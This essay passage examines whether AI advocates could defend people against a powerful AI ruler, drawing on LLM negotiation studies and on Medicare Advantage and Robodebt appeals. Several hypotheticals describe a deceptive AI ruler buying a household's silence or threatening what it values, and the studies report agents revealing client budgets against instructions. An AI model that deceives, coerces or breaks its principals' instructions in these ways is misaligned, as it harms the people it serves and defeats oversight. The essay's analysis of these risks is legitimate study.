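Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had AI agents negotiate the prices of real cars, homes and electronic devices for up to 30 rounds. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer knew its client's budget. Each of nine models played both buyer and seller against all nine, including itself.

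More capable models generally got better terms as both buyers and sellers. In a separate test with six sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, from half a billion to 32 billion parameters, larger versions got bigger discounts when buying and gave smaller discounts when selling.

The team also measured how much money a weak agent costs its client, using 39 sales that every pair of models completed. The baseline was a sale between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models in the experiment. Weaker models paid 1% to 2% more when they replaced the buyer and accepted prices 7% to 14% lower when they replaced the seller. The percentage loss in profit would be larger. If a seller paid $80 for something that normally sells for $100, a 9.5% price cut would reduce the profit from $20 to $10.50.

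In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the seller's model affected the discount more than the buyer's did. Changing the buyer moved the average discount by only 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. They did not test why, but one possible reason is that both sides start from a published price, so the discount depends mainly on how readily the seller lowers it. An advocate bargaining over a ruler's published plan would be in a similar position to the buyer, and the terms it gets might depend more on the ruler's willingness to change the plan than on the advocate's skill.

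### GPT-5.2 against a smaller model

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) studied a shop that buys stock from a supplier. The two agents must agree on a quantity and a total payment. Each item costs the supplier $30, and the shop sells it for $60. Demand averages either 80 or 40 items. The shop knows which, while the supplier knows only that the two are equally likely. The shop also knows the supplier's costs, so the supplier has no private information. If they don't agree within ten rounds, both get nothing.

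When GPT-5.2 sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, it earned $931 on average. When the models swapped roles, GPT-5-mini earned $680 as the seller. The swap changes the buyer as well as the seller, so the $251 difference doesn't measure how much a better seller is worth. Matches between two copies of the same model help to separate the two effects:

| Seller | Buyer | Seller's profit | Buyer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
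| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | $926 | $607 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | $931 | $562 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | $680 | $824 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | $777 | $655 |

The GPT-5.2 seller earned $154 more than the GPT-5-mini seller when the buyer was GPT-5-mini, and nearly $250 more when the buyer was GPT-5.2. The GPT-5.2 seller earned almost the same against either buyer, but the GPT-5-mini seller earned much less against the stronger one. A client who replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5.2 as its buyer would gain $169 against the GPT-5-mini seller and only $45 against the GPT-5.2 seller. These figures do not measure the value of private information, since the buyer always knew the demand and the seller never did. They also come from a single pair of models made by one company.

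General ability predicted bargaining results less well when comparing models from different companies. Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's most capable model in the study, kept only 27% of the gains when selling to the leading models from OpenAI and Google, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 48% when selling to its two rivals. An AI ruler could likewise be very capable in general but bargain badly, though its developers could probably train it to bargain better.

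Weak agents can also harm their clients when the opponent isn't strong. When the least capable models in the study bargained with copies of themselves, 19% of their deals lost money for one side, although their instructions forbade this. The most capable models never made such a deal. In one case, a buyer offered $2,400 for 40 items that it could expect to resell for about $2,161. A short program could have caught this, because checking whether a deal loses money takes much less skill than negotiating a good one. The same kind of check could be used on an advocate's deals if someone can quantify what the client would lose.

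### A secret test in an office market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which 69 of the company's employees traded their belongings through AI agents. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each agent received $100 to spend. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging service without consulting anyone.

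Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of using the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Only one of the Opus markets was real, and the employees did not learn which one until after a survey. The agents in the real market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference is roughly an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. Opus sold one broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same person for $38. The two roles mattered about equally here, so the seller's greater influence in the earlier experiment is not a general rule. Anthropic says the estimates may be too high if Opus was also better at finding promising trades.

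The people with weaker agents mostly seemed not to notice. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. That split could easily be due to chance, but a survey of 28 people could also miss a real preference. The participants were employees who had volunteered, and most stood to lose only a few dollars on a deal.

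If people can't tell that their advocate is weak, they won't ask for a better one, so a town should not wait for complaints. It could assign different advocates at random to similar cases and compare the results, as Anthropic did.

### What knowledge of the client is worth

The interviews in Anthropic's market lasted less than ten minutes, and one agent bought its client the same snowboard he already owned. An advocate that had known its client for years would be less likely to make that mistake. But it would also have to use what it knows to negotiate better terms, which AI agents often fail to do.

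In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of one model negotiate a car sale with ten terms, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty. Each agent always knew how much its own client cared about each term. The researchers varied whether an agent also saw a ranked list of the other side's priorities. A score of 0 means the client would do as well by walking away, and a score of 1 means the client got their ideal deal.

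| Who saw the other side's priorities | Buyer's result | Seller's result |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer. The seller did slightly worse, although this may be due to chance. The seller's written reasoning showed that it understood the buyer's priorities, but it tended to satisfy them without asking for enough in return. The team then made both agents write down before each offer what they would give and what they wanted for it. This did not make the deals more efficient, and when both sides knew each other's priorities, more negotiations failed.

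Every agent in the experiment knew exactly how much price mattered to its client, yet the final price followed the first price named far more closely than it followed either client's priorities. Knowing one's own client is therefore not enough, but the experiment doesn't show that it is useless, because the added knowledge was about the opponent.

Stronger agents may make better use of information. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 13 models bargain over a price with a programmed opponent that hid its limit, urgency and attitude. When the team revealed all three, Claude Opus 4.7 closed the whole gap between its usual results and a calculated best strategy. The much weaker GPT-4o-mini closed about 2% of its own, larger gap. It also did worse than a simple program that gave up a fixed share of the remaining ground with each offer.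 A weak advocate might therefore serve its client better by following a simple rule than by deciding each offer itself.

Agents can also leak information about their clients. Zhu's team told buyer agents not to reveal their budgets unless necessary, but many did so as soon as the seller asked. Some sellers then demanded the whole budget, even when it was above the retail price, and the buyers paid. Buyers with large budgets also generally bargained less hard.

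These results suggest that an advocate can share a client's priorities but should withhold the client's limit. The car buyer did better when the seller knew its priorities, while buyers who revealed the most they could pay did worse. In talks about the water plan, the advocate might say that a household needs a steady supply for a dialysis machine, but not that it would give up its pump for $200. Sharing priorities is safe only if the ruler responds as those car sellers did, because a deceptive ruler could threaten whatever the household valued most.

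### Institutions will have agents too

Kulveit doubts that personal AI representatives can keep people from losing power, since states and companies can afford to run stronger models for longer. Large organisations already hire better lawyers than individuals do, but he thinks AI will widen the gap. One person can sometimes outwit a company today because the company relies on human thinking, but a person using a cheap model can't expect to outwit a company that runs a far better one.

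His argument depends on coordination as well as strength. Even if every agent were equally capable, a company's agents would share one goal and all their information, while the agents of separate people would have different goals and find it hard to act together.

The sales experiments support the claim about strength, at least between models from the same company. Most of the losses were modest, but so were the differences between the models, and small losses add up over thousands of deals. The experiments don't test the claim about coordination, because each agent acted for a single client.

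One reader who replied to Kulveit proposed that the government give every citizen an equally powerful representative and have them all debate under fixed rules. This would stop rich people from buying better agents. Another reader objected that the rich would still pull ahead, because some profitable strategies take a lot of money to start. An AI ruler would also be the government, so it would be running the representatives. And making citizens equal to each other wouldn't make any of them equal to the ruler.

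Pooling is more promising. A third reader noted that AI representatives with shared values could coordinate much better than human negotiators do. If the town's 6,000 people without meters live in 2,400 households, and each household pays $10 a month, together they could spend $24,000 a month on one strong advocate. The pool would work well for a shared complaint, such as a demand figure that leaves people out. It would work less well for dividing up compensation, since some households would rather have cash and others would rather keep their pumps.

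Rules about time may help even more than a stronger agent. In a standard model of bargaining by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, the two sides take turns making offers, and a deal loses value with each round of delay. If the buyer makes the first offer, it should get this share of the gains:

(1 − s) / (1 − b × s)

Here b is the fraction of a deal's value that the buyer keeps after one round of delay, and s is the same fraction for the seller. A buyer who keeps 40% per round, facing a seller who keeps 90%, should get 0.1 / 0.64, or about 16%. If the buyer keeps 90% and the seller keeps 40%, the buyer should get about 94%.

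Liang and Xu told their agents both fractions. When each model bargained with a copy of itself, impatient buyers got 40% and patient ones got 71%, which is less extreme than the theory predicts. But in matches between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, changing the two sides' patience moved the buyer's share by about 40 percentage points, while changing the models moved it by about 17.

If the taps run low while the two sides talk, delay hurts only the town. A rule that keeps the old wells open until there is a deal would remove the pressure on the town to settle, and might help it more than a better model would. But a town that loses nothing by waiting could also hold up a good plan.

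Kulveit proposes a state that aims to empower its citizens, with personal representatives as a useful addition. That makes sense when the threat comes from companies. But when the state is itself the stronger agent, he assumes that it already has this aim, even though the advocates are supposed to protect people in case the state loses it.

### When the client cannot walk away

Someone who rejects an offer in a market keeps what they had. In Anthropic's market, the owner of the folding bike would have kept the bike if the offer had been refused. Being able to refuse limits how much a weak agent can lose, as long as it knows when to do so.

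Suppose a household would give up its pump for no less than $5,000, and closing the pump saves the ruler $8,000. If the ruler needs the household's consent, even a very poor advocate can protect its client by rejecting every offer below $5,000. Skill affects only how the two sides divide the remaining $3,000. But if the ruler can close the pump without consent, refusing leaves the household with no pump and no money. The household would then be better off accepting even $100, and the ruler doesn't have to offer anything. A brilliant advocate could do little more than a poor one, because the ruler needs nothing from the household.

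None of these experiments covers bargaining with a ruler that can carry out its plan without a deal. In Liang and Xu's study, both sides got nothing if they failed to agree, so each needed the other's agreement.

The advocate may still have something the ruler wants, such as the list of houses without meters. A ruler that wants correction would use the list to fix the plan, so there would be little to bargain over. An indifferent ruler would pay for the list only if a water shortage got in the way of its own aims. A deceptive ruler might pay the household to keep quiet. The advocate could then get its client excellent terms, perhaps a private water tank and $20,000, while the rest of the town still ran short of water in summer. Bargaining rewards an advocate for what its client receives, whether or not anyone corrects the plan. A pool is harder to buy off because the ruler would have to satisfy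 most of its members.

People could also gain bargaining power if they were able to leave. One of Kulveit's readers argued that much of the problem is that people can't leave a society that disempowers them, and hoped that future technology would let them live in space colonies. In the nearer future, a household could move to another town, but that doesn't help if the same ruler governs both towns.

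The law could instead give people a right to refuse. This would work for a private pump, but not for a shared pipeline. If each of the 2,400 households independently had a 99.9% chance of accepting a fair plan, the chance that all would accept would be only about 9%. A majority vote within the pool would avoid that deadlock, but the households that lost would again be unable to refuse.

Any right to refuse also has to bind the ruler. When a seller breaks a contract, the buyer can go to court. But if the ruler controls both the wells and the courts, it can agree to keep the wells open and then seal them a month later, unless an independent body can stop it.

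## Appeals against Medicare Advantage denials and Robodebt debts

Unlike bargaining, an appeal can put a dispute before somebody with the power to order a change. In the United States, patients appeal when private insurers in the Medicare programme refuse to pay for care. In Australia, people on welfare appealed against alleged debts from a government scheme known as Robodebt. The insurers and the Australian government had more resources and information than their challengers, but neither system was superintelligent, so these appeals are weak evidence about finding flaws in a far more intelligent ruler's plans. They are better evidence about the last of the four steps, getting the decision changed, because an authority doesn't need superior intelligence to ignore a ruling against it.

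### Five levels of appeal

Medicare is the American government's health insurance, mainly for people aged 65 and over. In 2024, 33 million people got it through Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays private insurers a fixed amount for each member. An insurer can therefore make more money by paying for less care. For some expensive services, such as chemotherapy or a stay in a nursing facility, the doctor needs the insurer's approval in advance, a requirement known as prior authorisation. If the insurer refuses, there are five levels of appeal:

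| Level | Who decides |
|---|---|
| 1 | The insurer, which reconsiders its own decision |
| 2 | An independent organisation under contract to Medicare |
| 3 | A judge or other hearing officer in the federal health department |
| 4 | The Medicare Appeals Council, in the same department |
| 5 | A federal court |

If the insurer upholds its denial, the case goes to the second level automatically. The patient has to request each later level, and the third and fifth levels take only cases above a minimum value.

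Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests in 2024 and fully or partly denied 4.1 million (7.7%), according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health research organisation KFF. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials. About 380,000 appeals therefore succeeded at least in part, and 3.6 million denials were not appealed.

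KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports a lower figure for 2025, 67%. But that figure covers only non-urgent requests to the largest insurers, and KFF calculated it differently, so it doesn't show that appeals have become harder to win.

Medicare Advantage insurers decide the first appeal against their own denials, as an AI ruler might, and they reverse most of the denials that people appeal. They have reasons to do so that a ruler might lack. An outside reviewer automatically checks every denial they uphold, and the agency that runs Medicare audits insurers and can fine them. The health department's inspector general has suggested that this outside review encourages insurers to take the first appeal seriously. As KFF points out, two other kinds of American health insurance, Medicaid managed care and the Affordable Care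 Act marketplaces, have no automatic outside review, and insurers there reversed 47% and 43% of appealed denials. Those programmes also serve different patients, which could explain some of the difference in reversal rates.

### Denials that nobody appealed

If 80.7% of the unchallenged denials were also wrong, insurers would have wrongly refused another 2.9 million requests. But people are probably more likely to appeal when they have good evidence or a doctor willing to help. Some appeals also succeed because the doctor adds a document missing from the original request, in which case the insurer's first decision may have been reasonable.

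*Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2022) gives a better estimate because it used a random sample of 250 denials that 15 of the largest insurers issued in one week of June 2019. It estimated that 13% of denied requests met Medicare's rules. Some insurers applied their own criteria, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan. Others asked for more documents when the file already contained enough evidence.

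If the 13% figure still held in 2024, 130 of every 1,000 denials would be wrong. Patients would appeal 115 of the 1,000 and win 93. If all 93 wins corrected wrong denials, 37 wrong denials would remain among the 885 that nobody appealed, or about 4%. If patients instead won all 93 by supplying missing documents, as many as 130 of the 885 could be wrong, or about 15%. Across the whole programme, between 150,000 and 530,000 wrong denials would have gone unchallenged. That is far fewer than 2.9 million, but it could still exceed the number of successful appeals.

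*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2026) shows an even wider gap between appeal rates and success rates for requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities. Many of these patients are leaving hospital and may be too ill to fight an insurer. In June 2024, 19 insurers denied 12% of the requests. Patients and doctors appealed only 18% of those denials and won 95% of the appeals, according to PALTmed (2026), a long-term care association. For rehabilitation hospitals, the American Hospital Association reports success rates on appeal from 14% to 86%, so a patient's chances may depend heavily on which insurer hears the appeal.

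### Algorithms on both sides

*Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) reports that 37% of large American health insurers surveyed in 2024 said they used AI for prior authorisation, and that there is little concrete evidence about how well these tools work. Medicare Advantage insurers may not judge medical need with an algorithm that ignores the patient's circumstances, and a health professional must review any denial on medical grounds. Patients have sued over particular algorithms, but the cases were still in the courts as of May 2026, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026).

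Several insurers say their AI never denies care. Stacie Sutter, who works for a company that does billing for hospitals and doctors, calls this technically true in TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*. She says the software approves simple requests and sends the rest to human reviewers, so it determines which patients risk a denial. Mello and colleagues worry that when AI also summarises the file, the summary may suggest the "right" answer to the reviewer.

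One contractor, naviHealth, handled half of the nursing-facility requests. AHA reports that naviHealth denied 14% of them, compared with 11% when insurers made the decisions themselves, and that insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's denials on appeal. These figures don't show whether software, staff or a different mix of patients caused the higher denial rate.

Patients can also use AI to contest denials. Fight Health Insurance lets them draft appeals for free with a system trained on earlier appeals and medical review decisions, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2025). HEALTH CARE un-covered's *When Insurance Says No, Some Patients Are Going Straight to the Top* describes a man with employer insurance, not Medicare, who used another service, Claimable, to help write an eleven-page appeal for spinal surgery coverage. He demanded his complete claim file and a named specialist who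 had no connection with the original denial, and he cited the regulations that supported each demand, which few patients could do alone.

Nobody seems to have measured whether these tools help patients win appeals. In *Decreasing Administrative Effort Related to Non-Approval of Image-guidED Procedures*, McCarthy, Ramalingam and colleagues (2026) tested appeal letters that four language models wrote for a simulated patient, but not how insurers respond to such letters. Nationally, patients and doctors appealed about the same share of Medicare Advantage denials in 2023 (11.7%) and 2024 (11.5%), although more people may have used AI since then.

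It is also unknown whether AI-written appeals are overwhelming reviewers. In a pilot programme in six states, private companies use AI to review requests in traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *Big Insurance, Big Tech, and the Hidden Use of AI*, from an advocacy group, reports long delays and backlogs there, but for first requests, not appeals. If AI led Medicare Advantage patients to appeal half of their denials, insurers would face about two million appeals a year instead of 470,000. They could hire more reviewers, automate the reviews or deny fewer requests. The same group found patent filings from subsidiaries of UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, for software that could write requests, decide them, appeal the denials and review the appeals. The filings don't show that anyone uses the software, but a company with such a system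 could control both the advocate and the judge.

If an insurer has always rejected appeals for a certain treatment, an AI advocate that learns from past appeals may predict that a new appeal will fail and advise the patient not to file it. Mello and colleagues warn that such predictions can entrench an insurer's past denials by treating them as correct.

### How Robodebt created false debts

Robodebt began in 2015 as a way to recover supposed welfare overpayments dating back to the 2010–11 financial year. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that its method, income averaging, was neither accurate nor lawful. The government took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly across 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the benefits it had paid. But the law based benefits on what people earned in each fortnight.

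Suppose a benefit pays A$600 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job and correctly claims A$600 a fortnight for the other half.

| | While working | While unemployed |
|---|---|---|
| Her real earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Her earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
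| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$600 |
| Benefit she was due, according to averaging | A$200 | A$200 |

Averaging makes it appear that she was overpaid A$400 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was unemployed, so she gets a bill for A$5,200 although she owes nothing. The table also shows that averaging would have given her A$200 in each fortnight when she was working, but she made no claim for those fortnights, so this does not reduce the bill.

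An advocate wouldn't need to be very intelligent to find this error, because the woman's payslips prove it. She also knew the one fact that mattered better than the government did. But the scheme put the burden of proof on the weaker side. It expected people to supply old pay records themselves, as BTW Media notes, and some of those records were more than five years old. Anyone who didn't respond lost by default. Some people couldn't respond because of disadvantage, disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

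### Why tribunal wins did not stop the scheme

People who did appeal could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which was independent of the department that ran the scheme. From 2016, the tribunal repeatedly ruled against income averaging. On 8 March 2017, tribunal member Terry Carney, a law professor, issued the first of five decisions that explained why the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission counted at least 424 tribunal cases that went against averaging, according to a minister's speech, the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. But each decision settled only one person's debt. The scheme wrongly took more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), so there was only about one such decision for every 900 of them.

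The government did not appeal to the tribunal's second tier, where the cases would have become public, so the rulings stayed private. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the Royal Commission's finding that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". An authority that expects to lose an important case can therefore accept many small defeats and keep its policy.

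The official who ran the department's appeals branch told the inquiry that she had not read a key ruling. She said her branch of 400 people couldn't read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per employee, on top of their other work. An AI system could read all of them in a day and report that hundreds rejected averaging. But the department had received legal advice in 2014 that averaging would be unlawful, so knowing about the decisions might not have been enough to stop it.

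A case in the Federal Court, where rulings are public, stopped the scheme. Legal aid lawyers first sued in early 2019 on behalf of a nurse, Madeleine Masterton, but the government cancelled her debt, which left the court with little to decide. They then sued on behalf of Deanna Amato, and in November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was unlawful. It had used the same argument to justify everyone else's debts, so it could no longer treat the defeat as an isolated case. That month, it announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). The scheme ended in 2020, more than three years after the tribunal's first rulings against it.

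### What an AI advocate could improve

| | Medicare Advantage | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Independent review | Automatic if the insurer rejects an appeal | Only if the person applied to the tribunal |
| Reasons for the decision | A letter, often hard to understand | A notice that didn't make the averaging clear |
| Cost of appealing | No fee, but paperwork and delayed care | No fee, but a search for old pay records |
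| Effect of one win | Helps one patient | Helped one person, until the Federal Court case |

An AI advocate could help most by reducing the effort of appealing. It could gather records, write the appeal and meet the deadline for someone too ill or distressed to do so. If every client's advocate appealed by default, people would no longer lose because they didn't respond. Insurers would then have to defend their weakest denials as well as the ones patients chose to fight.

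An AI advocate could also help uncover the reasons for a decision when they are unclear. An advocate with one client might not guess how the government had calculated a debt, but one with a thousand clients could compare their notices and see that each calculation used one twenty-sixth of the person's yearly income. However, Mello and colleagues report that fewer than a quarter of insurers tell doctors when they have used AI, and an advocate can't always work out how a complicated model operates from its results. It therefore needs a legal right to see the file, like the one the man with the spinal injury relied on.

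Advocates can reuse a winning argument even when the decision isn't binding. *AI Denials & AI Appeals*, a newsletter for patients, gives the example of an insurer that demands an X-ray before a more detailed scan (Unell, 2026). If a California regulator has overturned one such denial, AI can quote the regulator in the next patient's appeal. But winning the same argument repeatedly is slow. If all 381,000 Robodebt victims had appealed, a tribunal that made 13,000 decisions a year would have needed 29 years to hear them. One hearing would have been enough if a rule had applied Carney's first decision to everyone with an averaged debt.

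Whether one win binds later cases and whether the reviewer is independent both depend on institutions. The Australian Government has accepted all 56 of the Royal Commission's recommendations, at least in principle, and several aim to stop officials from ignoring tribunal decisions. In the United States, some members of Congress want to penalise insurers that lose too many appeals. This could encourage insurers to deny fewer valid requests, but they could also avoid the penalty by rejecting more appeals. The automatic outside review makes that harder if the penalty also counts denials the outside reviewer overturns.

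The United States and Australia both had courts that could overrule the stronger party, and the Australian government obeyed when it lost. Under an AI ruler, the town would need a similar body to extend a ruling about one private pump to every house without a meter.
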